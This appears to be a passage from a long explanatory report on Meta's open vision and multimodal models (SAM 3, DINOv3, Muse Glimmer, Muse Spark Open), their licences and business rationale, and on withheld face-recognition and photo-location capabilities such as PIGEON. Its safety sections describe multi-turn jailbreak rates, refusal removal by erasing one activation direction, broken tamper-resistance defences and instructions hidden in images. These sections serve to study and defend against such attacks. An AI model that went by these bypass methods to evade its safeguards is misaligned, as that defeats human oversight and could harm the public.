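| DINOv3 (2025) | Gated | Public | Public | Withheld | None | DINOv3 License |

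For SAM 3D, Meta published weights, inference code and a benchmark.

Carion and colleagues' SAM 3 repository offers three test sets but not Meta's training sets or AI verifiers. In one of the paper's experiments, a model trained only on 15 existing datasets, with hard negatives added, scored 23.7 on SA-Co/Gold, while one also trained on Meta's own two image sets scored 47.4. These short training runs give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that an outsider starting from existing datasets and Meta's code would get about half the performance.

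The verifiers may be just as valuable. In another experiment, the team left food and drink out of the training data, then tested three ways of teaching SAM 3 the subject. Pictures labelled by people and AI together worked well. Pictures labelled by SAM 3 and checked only by the AI verifiers worked slightly less well at first but eventually caught up. Unchecked masks from SAM 3 helped a little but stayed far behind. Anyone with the verifiers could therefore adapt SAM 3 to a new subject without paying people to label pictures, but Meta withheld them. Outsiders can fine-tune Llama 3.2 into verifiers, but they would first need a great many human decisions to train it on.

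### DINOv3, trained on pictures without labels

Meta trained DINOv3, released in August 2025, on images without labels or captions. The training uses two networks, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same image. It adjusts the student's weights so that the student's output matches the teacher's, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also predicts the teacher's features for patches of the image that are missing from its own input.

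The trained model produces an embedding for the whole picture and one for each small square patch. With the patch embeddings, other software can segment objects, estimate depth or find the same point in two photographs. During long training runs, however, they got worse even while the whole-picture embeddings improved. Meta's remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a penalty to the training:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

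X_S contains the student's patch embeddings, one per row and scaled to length 1. X_G contains those of an earlier version of the model, whose patch embeddings were better. Each entry of X Xᵀ is the cosine similarity of two patches, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' similarities. The embeddings can therefore keep changing as long as patches that were similar to each other remain so.

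The largest DINOv3 model has about seven billion weights, and Meta distilled it into smaller ones that run on modest hardware. The training set has about 1.7 billion pictures, selected from roughly 17 billion in public Instagram posts. Meta published none of these pictures, nor the 142 million used to train DINOv2. Meta says the Instagram pictures had already passed the platform's moderation. Outsiders can't check this, but publishing the set would have given Instagram users' photographs to strangers.

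Meta also released two versions of DINOv3 trained on 493 million Maxar satellite images, but withheld the images. Each pixel covers 0.6 metres, so a car is about seven pixels long. Meta's main example of the models' use is forestry. It reports that in a region of Kenya, DINOv3 cut the average error in measuring tree height to 1.2 metres, from 4.1 metres with DINOv2. The weights spare users the cost of training on satellite images, which few organisations could afford, but users still have to buy or find images of the places they want to study.

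### The uses that Meta cites

Meta's *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects* highlights the company's own products. SAM 3 and SAM 3D power View in Room on Facebook Marketplace, which shows shoppers how a lamp or table would look in their home. In November 2025 Meta also promised effects for Edits, its Instagram video app, that creators could apply to a chosen person or object. These are benefits of building the models, but Meta could have had them without publishing any weights.

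Uses outside Meta make a better case for publication, and they fit Meta's argument that open models help everyone build. Two conservation groups worked with Meta to label over 10,000 camera-trap videos covering more than 100 species, and the dataset is public. Meta also wrote in July 2026 about its models' part in the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science. Some uses protect privacy. Meta's demo site has templates for pixelating faces and number plates in videos, which would be tedious to do by hand in every frame.

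### The SAM License, clause by clause

The terms of Meta's *SAM License* (2025) date from 19 November, the day Meta released SAM 3. Carion and colleagues describe the release as open source, but ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, lists the licence as "Proprietary Free" (*SAM License 2025-11-19*, 2025). The table compares this licence with SAM 2's.

| Subject (SAM License clause) | SAM License | Apache 2.0 |
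|---|---|---|
| Basic rights (1.a) | Free use, copying, modification and redistribution worldwide | The same |
| Redistribution (1.b.i) | Only under the same agreement, with a copy attached; this covers modified versions too | Modified versions may carry other terms; the licence text and notices must stay |
| Publications (1.b.ii) | Researchers must acknowledge SAM | No such duty |
| Law (1.b.iii) | Users must obey applicable law, including privacy and trade law | No such clause, though the law applies anyway |
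| Reverse engineering (1.b.iv) | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Trade controls and banned uses (1.b.v) | No users under sanctions; no activities under US arms-export rules; no end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including" military, nuclear, espionage and weapons uses | No restrictions |
| Lawsuits (5.b) | The licence ends for anyone who sues claiming that SAM infringes their rights; users must cover third-party claims against Meta over their use | Only the patent licence ends, and only after a patent suit |
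| Termination (6) | Meta may end the agreement after any breach; the user must then delete the files | No duty to delete |
| Changes (8) | Meta may change the terms with immediate effect, in a similar spirit | Existing copies keep their terms |

DINOv3's licence, from three months earlier, follows the same template and has the same list of banned uses.

The military clause is ambiguous. Meta bans activities under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on arms exports, along with "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to military or warfare purposes". On a broad reading, this covers all military use. It would also bar "nuclear industries" from using the models, even to inspect a power station's pipes for cracks. But the words after "including" could just be examples of what trade controls prohibit, in which case an army that may lawfully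 receive American software could argue that the clause doesn't apply to it. A court might have to decide between these readings, and none seems to have done so.

The licence prohibits espionage but does not mention surveillance or biometric identification, so a police force or shop that lawfully tracks people through camera footage would not obviously breach it. Users seem to assume otherwise. After Meta turned down a request for SAM 3, an independent researcher made a public appeal that listed both uses among the "prohibited applications" the project would avoid.

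The ban on reverse engineering is odd for a model whose weights and code anyone can read. It forbids attempts to "discover the underlying components" of SAM. Read literally, that could cover research into how the model works, although clause 1.a allows modification and Meta supplies fine-tuning code. Meta probably doesn't intend to stop such research, but a university lawyer may still worry about the wording.

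The larger gap is that the agreement covers the model, code and documentation but has no clause on what people do with the masks SAM 3 produces. The researcher above wanted SAM 3 to label pictures of industrial materials as training data for YOLO, a family of small, fast detectors. The trained detector would contain none of Meta's weights. It is unsettled whether it would count as a "derivative work", but its owner could plausibly argue that the SAM License doesn't apply to it. If that is right, a military contractor would still breach the agreement by labelling its pictures with SAM 3, but whoever received the finished detector might have no obligations to Meta.

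### After the download

The form on Meta's *sam3.1* page asks for the applicant's name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, and records the location of their internet connection. Meta rejects some applicants, and a developer in China who makes 3D game assets reported being rejected without a stated reason. Both this developer and the materials researcher described harmless projects, but their cases don't show how Meta decides.

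SAM 3 is available without Meta's approval from at least three mirrors. Cubert, a German company, hosts a copy on Hugging Face and states on its page, *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)*, that Meta's version is gated and this one is not. SceneWorks' *sam3-mlx* is an identical copy of the weights, hosted so that the company's Mac app can fetch them without Meta's access procedure. A third mirror, *SAM3*, offers the model "for easier access". All three pass on the SAM License and seem to comply with it, since it allows redistribution and doesn't require redistributors to check who is downloading. The gate therefore applies only to Meta's own page, and people can easily avoid it by finding a mirror.

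Copies also exist outside Hugging Face. One user has uploaded SAM 3D Objects, the part of SAM 3D by Chen, Chu and colleagues, to a code host where people log in with WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. People who don't want to run SAM 3.1 themselves can pay for Reka's *SAM 3.1* service, which starts at $0.002 an image.

As copies spread, some users don't learn of the licence terms. Mixpeek, which sells search tools for images and video, wrongly lists SAM 3.1's licence as Apache 2.0, and a customer who relies on that listing will believe that military use is allowed. The error may also weaken Meta's legal position. Under Meta's agreement, anyone who uses the model is bound without signing anything, but American courts are often reluctant to enforce such terms against people who had no clear notice of them. Someone who found the files on a mislabelled page could argue that they had no such notice,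 unlike someone who filled in Meta's form.

Only Meta, as the rights holder, can enforce the licence, so a person harmed by misuse has no claim under it. Meta would first have to discover a breach. A published paper on SAM 3 in drones names its authors, but Meta could not detect private use on a disconnected computer. If it found a breach, Meta could end the agreement and demand deletion, ask a hosting site to remove a copy, or sue in California, where the licence places all disputes, though a foreign army is unlikely to appear in court there. Governments can punish breaches of sanctions or export law regardless of the licence.

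No lawsuit, takedown or termination under the SAM or DINOv3 licences appears to be public as of October 2026. Meta's handling of its language models offers some precedent. In 2023 Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a tool for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights, but copies kept circulating. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the army had adapted a Llama model for military work. Meta replied that its terms forbade this, and it seems to have had few other options.

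So the licence mainly affects people who read licences. A defence contractor with a legal department has to avoid SAM 3 or ask Meta for permission, and a university may tell its staff to do the same. This restriction has some value, because such organisations have the money and engineers to build a model into a working product. Hugging Face counted 79,176 downloads on Meta's *SAM 3.1* page in one month in the summer of 2026. Some of these users surely changed their plans because of the terms, but nobody has measured how many.

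Even a contractor who obeys the ban doesn't lose much. SAM 2.1 remains under Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict military use, and it outlines an object from one click as well as SAM 3 does. To find objects by name, the contractor can give it the bounding boxes from an open detector, as Meta did in the first phase of its data engine. One such pairing, of the detector OWLv2 and the original SAM, scored 24.6 on SA-Co/Gold to SAM 3's 54.1, a large gap for someone who wants to search for anything. But a contractor who cares about a few kinds of vehicle will have labelled examples, and in the RF100-VL test ten examples per category brought an older open detector within three points of SAM 3.

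## Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open: why companies give multimodal models away

Meta published the weights of two multimodal models, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, in August and October 2026, after keeping the first Muse model closed. These releases are harder to explain than SAM's, because other companies sell access to similar models and Meta now sells access to its own. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends them mainly as a way of spreading power. The business case is good for the small model and more mixed for the large one. The safety case is plausible for some dangers but weak for those where a single attacker can do great harm, since anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals.

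### Open, closed, then partly open

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an open letter alongside Llama 3.1. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling open source "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. He also gave business reasons in the letter, including that Meta did not want to depend on a rival's closed platform the way its phone apps depend on Apple's. Meta also didn't sell access to models, so it lost no revenue by publishing one.

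A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. By then Meta had formed a research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* describes a turn towards models that Meta could keep proprietary and charge for. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that the group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without public weights. In July Meta launched version 1.1 and an API, which *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes as the company's first paid access to its models.

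On 10 August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*, and Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow "in coming weeks". Muse Spark Open appeared a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026).

### What Meta released and what it kept

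| | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 30 billion | 816 billion, of which 42 billion work on each token |
| Input | Text and images | Text, images, audio and video |
| Origin | Distilled from Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Custom, with a revenue threshold for sellers |
| Storage at one byte per weight | 30 gigabytes | 816 gigabytes |

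Glimmer processes pictures with a component that Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) calls a perception encoder. Such an encoder usually cuts the picture into small squares and computes an embedding for each. Another layer converts the embeddings into the format the language model uses for words, so the model can process a picture and a question as one sequence. In the version for home computers, the encoder is a separate file that users can leave out if they only want text.

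Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In its classic form, training minimises

L = −Σ_v p_T(v) · log p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible next word v. Suppose the teacher looks at a photograph of a tram and gives "tram" 0.70, "bus" 0.25 and "lorry" 0.05. A human caption would only supply the word "tram". The student also learns from the other two numbers that a tram looks much more like a bus than like a lorry. Public weights make this easier for everyone else, because an outsider can read off all the teacher's probabilities, while a hosted service may return only the chosen word.

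Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) explains that each specialised layer has 256 sub-networks, or experts, and uses only 8 of them for each token (a fragment of a word or other input). The model therefore does about as much calculation as one with 42 billion weights, but the computer must hold all 816 billion. Meta tuned it to run on two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is enough to hold the weights at one byte each but not at two. Muse Glimmer needs about 15 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

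Meta kept its strongest models, the Muse Wonder series, behind its API. It also withheld the training data. Meta (2026) published a summary of the data behind Muse Spark, but it lists only general categories, such as public Facebook and Instagram posts. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin assessed the summary in July. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives it 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness, on its criteria for the document itself. An outsider can't search such a summary for abuse images or private photographs the way Thiel searched LAION-5B.

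### Licences that charge resellers

Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence lets a company sell access to the model without asking Meta. It also lets a defence contractor use Glimmer to describe drone footage, although nine months earlier Meta had added a ban on military uses to the SAM License.

Muse Spark Open has stricter terms. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $20 million over the previous 12 months must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before it offers the model, or "derivative outputs", through an API. A hospital group with $2 billion in revenue could therefore use the model on its own scans for free, and a start-up with $5 million could sell access to it, but a hosting company with $300 million would need a separate agreement to do so.

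The Chinese company Moonshot AI had set the same threshold in July for Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. They expect Moonshot to get a share of the revenue from deals with these platforms. Meta can presumably do the same.

Meta's phrase "derivative outputs" is broad and might cover a service that checks customers' photographs with Muse Spark Open and returns labels through an API. Moonshot's licence is clearer on this point because it exempts products that only embed the model in a particular feature, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

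Some licences also require users to advertise the developer. Meta required anyone distributing Llama, or a product containing it, to display "Built with Llama". Moonshot has a branding rule for companies with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence requires no attribution beyond keeping the legal notices, so a company can build on the model without showing Meta's name to its customers.

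A revenue threshold doesn't prevent misuse, since stalkers and terrorist groups are unlikely to sell API access. It probably also puts Muse Spark Open outside the EU's definition of open source.

### Meta's business reasons, tested

One common explanation is that Meta wants to lower the price of what its rivals sell. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so cheap AI would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Meta. PPC Land observed that Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising. Any company with suitable chips can offer a model with public weights, so hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of running it. OpenRouter's *Meta* page for Glimmer lists three offers between $0.30 and $0.35 per million input tokens and between $1.20 and $1.50 per million output tokens. Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for the much larger Kimi K3.

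This explanation works for Glimmer, though only for tasks that a model of its size does well. It works less well for Muse Spark Open, because any payment that large hosts owe Meta limits how far they can cut their prices. Meta could also undercut competitors without releasing weights. When it launched Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, Zuckerberg promised multimodal models "at very low cost" (Fortune, 2026). The 2024 letter's point about lost revenue no longer holds either, since a customer who downloads Muse Spark Open might otherwise have paid for Meta's API.

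Another explanation is that Meta wants its own tools to become the standard. If developers build around a company's model, chip makers tune their hardware for it, programmers learn its quirks, and switching becomes harder. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced on the day of release that the model already worked in Hugging Face's own software and in llama.cpp and vLLM, two popular programs for running models.

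But these programs run nearly everyone's models. Llama.cpp is named after Meta's Llama but now runs Chinese models just as well, so a developer can often switch by changing one line of a settings file. Llama was the obvious choice for open-weight work in 2023, but by August 2026 The Nightly described it as apparently heading for retirement. Having the standard model seems to benefit a company for a year or two. The tools built around the model last longer, but Meta doesn't own most of them.

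Outsiders can also improve a published model. They compress it, fix errors and adapt it to new hardware, and the developer can copy their work for free. By the day after Glimmer's release, Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page already included an outside build for Unsloth, a fine-tuning tool. With Muse Spark Open, much of the visible engineering was Meta's contribution to outside software. Meta contributed code to SGLang, a program for running models, and claims that the code speeds up individual operations by a factor of 1.03 to 3.95. The gain for the whole system on AMD's MI350 chips was 3%.

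Meta learns little from people who run its models privately, because their pictures and questions never reach it. It learns more from its closed service, where it sells a "contributor" version of Muse Spark 1.2 at a heavy discount to customers who let it train on their prompts and the model's answers. A company that mainly wanted outsiders to improve its models would try to get more of this data, but publishing weights reduces how much it gets.

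Recruitment is the weakest of the usual reasons for giving models away. Researchers like to publish, and engineers who already know a company's models are cheaper to train. But Meta staffed its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, when it was moving away from open models, reportedly by offering enormous pay packages. Openness may still matter to academics and junior engineers, though there is little evidence either way.

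The last reason is competition with Chinese open-weight models. A business that wants to run a strong model on its own computers, perhaps because its pictures are confidential, has to choose from the models it can download. If the best of these are Chinese, American businesses will build on them, and many already do. According to data cited by The Indian Express, US companies account for 30 to 46 per cent of business use of Chinese open-weight models through gateways such as OpenRouter. Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* that US officials were discussing sanctions on Chinese AI developers in the summer of 2026. Any such restriction would send customers towards American open-weight models.

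Meta describes Muse Spark Open as the most capable open-weight model from a US company, which is a narrower claim than being the most capable overall. In Meta's own results, it scored 76.4 on a coding test where Kimi K3 scored 85, but it beat Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using tools. Competition with China seems to be the best business explanation for releasing the large model, because customers who insist on downloading weights would not have bought Meta's closed service anyway. It can't have been the only reason, because Axios reported in April, three months before Kimi K3 appeared, that Meta would resume open releases.

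### What other developers say

Moonshot had more pressing reasons than Meta to give its models away. Its first Kimi model was closed, and according to Graham and Xu it did so badly that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. When Kimi K3 came out in July, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers within days. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that public weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines. The analyst Poe Zhao calls this a "distribution strategy" in The Indian Express' *What Chinese AI model Kimi's success says about the next phase*, because Chinese labs lack the worldwide cloud platforms and business customers of their American rivals. Meta has billions of users and its own data centres, so it doesn't need other organisations to host its models.

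Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen-VL vision-language models, is in a position closer to Meta's. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Alibaba rents out computers, so it can earn money when people run a free Qwen model on its cloud. It has also kept some of its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max, for its paid service, much as Meta does with Muse Wonder.

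Nvidia presents its open Nemotron models, some of which read images and video, as a help to developers everywhere. This is easy to believe because most of those developers will run what they build on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gains from nearly any use of AI, so it has little reason to charge for models. It also publishes much of Nemotron's training data.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, gives a scientific reason for releasing models. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) says the strongest open-weight vision-language models had learned largely from the outputs of closed ones, so outside researchers still didn't know how to build a good one from scratch. The institute had people describe pictures aloud, trained Molmo on the transcripts, and published the data with the weights. Glimmer doesn't help with this problem because it learned from a Meta model whose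 training data are private.

Only the Allen Institute's reason for releasing models requires it to publish the training data as well. Only Nvidia and the Allen Institute have no obvious incentive to keep their best vision model closed. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot could each stop publishing their models if the strategy no longer benefited them, and Meta has already stopped once.

### Spreading power as a safety measure

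Zuckerberg's essay rejects the view that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make AI safe (Griffin and Wagner, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, 2026). He also fears control by a few individuals, companies or governments, or by "AI itself" (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026).

Zuckerberg's case for public weights is stronger than the slogan about openness suggests. If governments allowed only three companies to run the most capable models, everyone else would have to trust those companies and the governments that license them, and nobody outside would have a comparable tool for catching their mistakes or resisting their abuses. If the weights are public, a hospital or a newspaper can run the model without permission, and no company can cut off their access or quietly change the model's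 behaviour. Attackers get the model too, but Zuckerberg argued in his 2024 letter that governments and large institutions have far more computing power than small groups of criminals, so they can run more copies and hold the criminals in check.

This reasoning is fairly good for software security. A company can use a model to search its own code for flaws and fix them before criminals use the same model to find them. The reasoning fails when defence is slow or impossible. A laboratory with a thousand copies of a model still needs months to produce a vaccine, and one successful attack could be enough. It also fails for many private harms. If a man uses a vision model to search for photographs of his former partner, having the same model on her laptop does not protect her.

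Access would also remain unequal. PPC Land notes that the essay covers concentrated power and broad distribution but not the case in between, where everyone has access and some have much more computing power. Running Muse Spark Open takes two expensive computers or a rented server, while a large company can run thousands of copies. Meta's conduct is another problem for the argument. If the danger is that a few companies control the strongest models, publishing Muse Wonder would reduce it more than publishing Glimmer, and Meta has not published Wonder.

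Critics also reject the choice that Zuckerberg offers. Jeremy Daly's *The Future is for Everyone Meta* lists other options, including independent audits, liability for harm and regulation of high-risk uses. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, told Fortune (2026) that governments should pause advanced AI development and favour controllable tools. A pause would give governments considerable power over AI, so it doesn't address Zuckerberg's worry. Audits and liability address it at least partly, because they limit companies' conduct without determining who may own a model.

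### What a download removes

The strongest objection to the balance-of-power argument comes from Meta's own *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026, which covers the original closed model. Meta found that without safeguards the model probably posed a "high risk" in chemistry and biology, meaning that Meta could not rule out a material contribution to an attack. Meta released the model only after adding protections that it judged had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

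Those protections were refusals of dangerous requests, systems to detect and deter persistent abusers, and monitoring of users' long-term behaviour. The last two run on Meta's servers, so a downloaded model comes without them. The refusals scored 98.0% and 99.4% on two tests of biological and chemical requests, but Meta measured these scores on its hosted system rather than on the model alone.

Users can often get past refusals even without changing the weights. In another of Meta's tests, an automated attacker rephrased its requests over several turns and got Muse Spark to break content rules 44.6% of the time. The rate was 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 81.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before launch, Meta fixed most of the successful attacks that outside testers found on the hosted service, but it can't do this for copies on other people's computers.

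Someone willing to change a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, but Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that fine-tuning isn't always necessary. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one direction in the internal activity that distinguished requests the model would refuse from those it would answer. When they erased this direction from the weights, the models rarely refused and otherwise worked almost as well as before. The method probably also works on multimodal models, because they too produce refusals in their language part.

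### Attempts to make safeguards last

Researchers have tried to train models that resist such changes. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated attacks during training. In simplified form, they looked for weights θ that minimise

L_keep(θ) + λ · average over attacks of L_resist(attack(θ))

L_keep is low when the model remains useful, and attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. L_resist is low when the harmful ability is still missing after that attack, and λ sets how much L_resist counts. The original paper reported that the defence resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But Qi, Wei and colleagues broke it by modestly changing the attack's settings (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). A real attacker can keep trying settings until one works,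 so a defence that holds only against the attacks it was tested on offers little protection.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has held up better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times what earlier defences withstood, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and with a multimodal model a photograph of a textbook page might be enough to supply it.

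A developer can also accept that users will remove the safeguards and measure how dangerous the model is without them. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then they did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had not rated as high-risk in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) relies on the same worst-case estimates for two later models. The gpt-oss models handle only text, but the approach would work for multimodal ones. It seems to be the most useful of these methods because it doesn't depend on safeguards staying in place.

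Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models, and that the model met release criteria based on its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Zuckerberg has also promised that Meta's independent board will approve such criteria and review whether releases meet them. After the first Muse Spark, Meta said its safety reports would give the evaluation results, the reasons for each decision and the remaining limitations. As of mid-October 2026, it doesn't seem to have published such a report for Muse Spark Open, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra training still works after an hour of fine-tuning.

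### Requests hidden in pictures

Users can also get around refusals with images. Developers teach refusals largely with written examples, but a request in a picture reaches the language model as image embeddings instead of text. The model may therefore read and follow a request that it would refuse if it were typed.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes a red-team report in which testers hid instructions in image files given to two multimodal models from the French company Mistral. The models were 60 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to the sexual exploitation of children, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. Such ratios can exaggerate a difference, because 60 times a very low rate may still be low. Enkrypt AI, which ran the tests, also sells AI security products, but the result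 fits the mechanism.

Meta's April scorecard gives no separate figure for harmful requests made through images or video. The closest measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems and includes questions with pictures. Muse Spark scored 49.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 49.5, while human virologists with internet access had averaged about 22 on questions in their own fields. The test measures knowledge rather than refusals, so it can't show whether a harmful request made with a picture would get past the safeguards.

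Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on difficult steps in making chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical questions, compared with 53.3 for the best open model. On the biological questions it scored 50.0 and the open model 56.3, and both scored 92.0 on carrying out operations. By these figures, publishing Muse Spark in April would have added some risk in chemistry and little in biology. Meta would have to repeat the comparison for Muse Spark Open, which comes from a later version.

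## Face recognition and photo location: capabilities that developers held back

Perception models can help a stalker by naming a stranger in a photograph or by working out where it was taken. In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to name people, and a Stanford team kept the weights of its photo locator, PIGEON, private. In 2024 two Harvard students built I-XRAY, glasses that identified passers-by, and didn't publish the code. Withholding PIGEON's weights probably delayed misuse by less than a year, and withholding I-XRAY's code probably delayed anyone who can program by a few days. OpenAI's refusals didn't delay people willing to pay for a face search service, but they did keep face naming out of a very popular product.

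### GPT-4V's refusals

GPT-4V was a version of GPT-4 that accepted pictures, and it ran only on OpenAI's servers. It was supposed to refuse requests to identify a person in a photograph or to say whether two photographs showed the same person. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) gives privacy, privacy laws and the possibility of biased answers as reasons for caution with faces. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse questions about a person's race or age, and questions that a picture can't answer, such as who is more dangerous.

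Blind people were among those most affected by the limits on face recognition. Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people with poor sight, had tested the model with 16,000 blind and low-vision users by September 2023. These users repeatedly asked to know about the faces of people they met, which sighted people learn by looking. OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone. The company left open whether models should name public figures such as Alan Turing, and whether blind users should get special treatment.

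OpenAI tested GPT-4V's refusals to identify people on public collections of celebrity photographs, pictures of members of Congress, and photographs of employees, who represented private people. The model refused more than 98% of requests, and its accuracy fell to 0%. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. The score of zero therefore shows that the model had stopped answering, but doesn't measure how many of the faces it could have named.

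GPT-4 could probably have named mostly famous people. The Decoder reported in 2023 that it recognised prominent people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not people with few pictures online. Clearview AI and PimEyes, which are built to search for faces, could do far more. OpenAI had also openly released CLIP, which could recognise some celebrities but not reliably, in 2021.

ChatGPT's refusals to identify people from photos added little protection against a determined stalker, who could already buy access to a better face search service. They were still worth having, because many people who would never sign up for such a service might have tried ChatGPT on a stranger in a bar. The refusals lasted only because OpenAI kept the model's weights private, since anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals.

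OpenAI did not list identifying a photo's location among the requests that GPT-4V had to refuse. It acknowledged the privacy risk, but found that the model generally did not identify locations more precisely than the city.

### How PIGEON locates a photograph

*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that plays GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark its location on a map. The model uses four pictures as input, which together show the full 360-degree view from a spot. Its developers started from OpenAI's published CLIP weights and trained them further on captions made from map and climate data, such as "This location has a temperate oceanic climate."

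1. It divides the world into 2,203 cells. The software starts with small administrative districts and merges neighbours until each cell has enough training pictures, but never across a national border. It splits crowded districts around clusters of pictures. Road signs and markings often change at borders, so these cells have more in common visually than squares on a grid would.
2. It gives each cell a probability, using a single layer on top of CLIP's image encoder.
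3. It refines the guess within the five most probable cells by comparing the new picture with training pictures from each.

An ordinary classifier would treat a guess in the next district as no better than one on another continent. Haas and colleagues avoided this by giving partial credit to nearby cells during training. The target value for cell i is

y_i = exp(−(d_i − d_own) / 75)

where d_i is the distance in kilometres from the photograph's true location to the centre of cell i, and d_own is the distance to the centre of its own cell. Suppose that the true location is 30 km from the centre of its own cell. That cell gets a value of 1. A neighbour whose centre is 60 km away gets e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67, and a cell 330 km away gets e^(−4) ≈ 0.02. The training loss is −Σ y_i · log p_i, where p_i is the probability that the model gives to cell i, so the model gains from putting some probability on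 the right region even when it can't tell which district it is in.

For the refinement, the team grouped the training pictures in each cell into clusters and averaged the embeddings of each cluster. In each of the five candidate cells, PIGEON finds the cluster most like the new picture. It turns the five distances into probabilities and multiplies each by the probability of its cell. For example, if cell A has a probability of 0.5 and its best cluster has 0.2, it scores 0.10. Cell B, with 0.3 and 0.6, scores higher at 0.18. PIGEON then answers with the coordinates of the most similar training picture in the highest-scoring cluster. Refinement raised the share of guesses within one kilometre from 1.3% to 4.8%.

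On 5,000 new Street View locations, the finished model had a median error of 44.35 km and identified the correct country for 92% of them. It got within 25 km for 40.4% of the locations and within 1 km for 5.4%. Haas and colleagues entered it in 458 GeoGuessr matches against people who didn't know they were playing a machine. It did better than players in the top division, the best 0.01%, and then won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals.

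Ordinary photographs are harder to locate because they show only one direction. In the team's experiments, the median error fell by more than half when the model had four pictures instead of one. The team trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, to locate single pictures, using over four million photographs from Flickr and Wikipedia. Its median error was 147.3 km on IM2GPS3k, a standard test of 3,000 Flickr photographs.

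### Why the Stanford team kept the weights

Haas and colleagues published the code for their photo location model "for academic validation" but not the weights. They saw good uses in journalism, navigation and teaching geography, but worried about privacy and military use, especially as such models become more precise. They noted that the US Army and the Department of Defense had funded recent work in the field. They admitted that no system of the time, including theirs, could reliably identify the street where a photo was taken.

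That admission makes the weights look fairly harmless, because a stalker who knows only that a photograph was taken within 44 km of a point is still far from finding an address. A government sorting a million photographs by region would find PIGEON more useful, but governments can pay for their own models.

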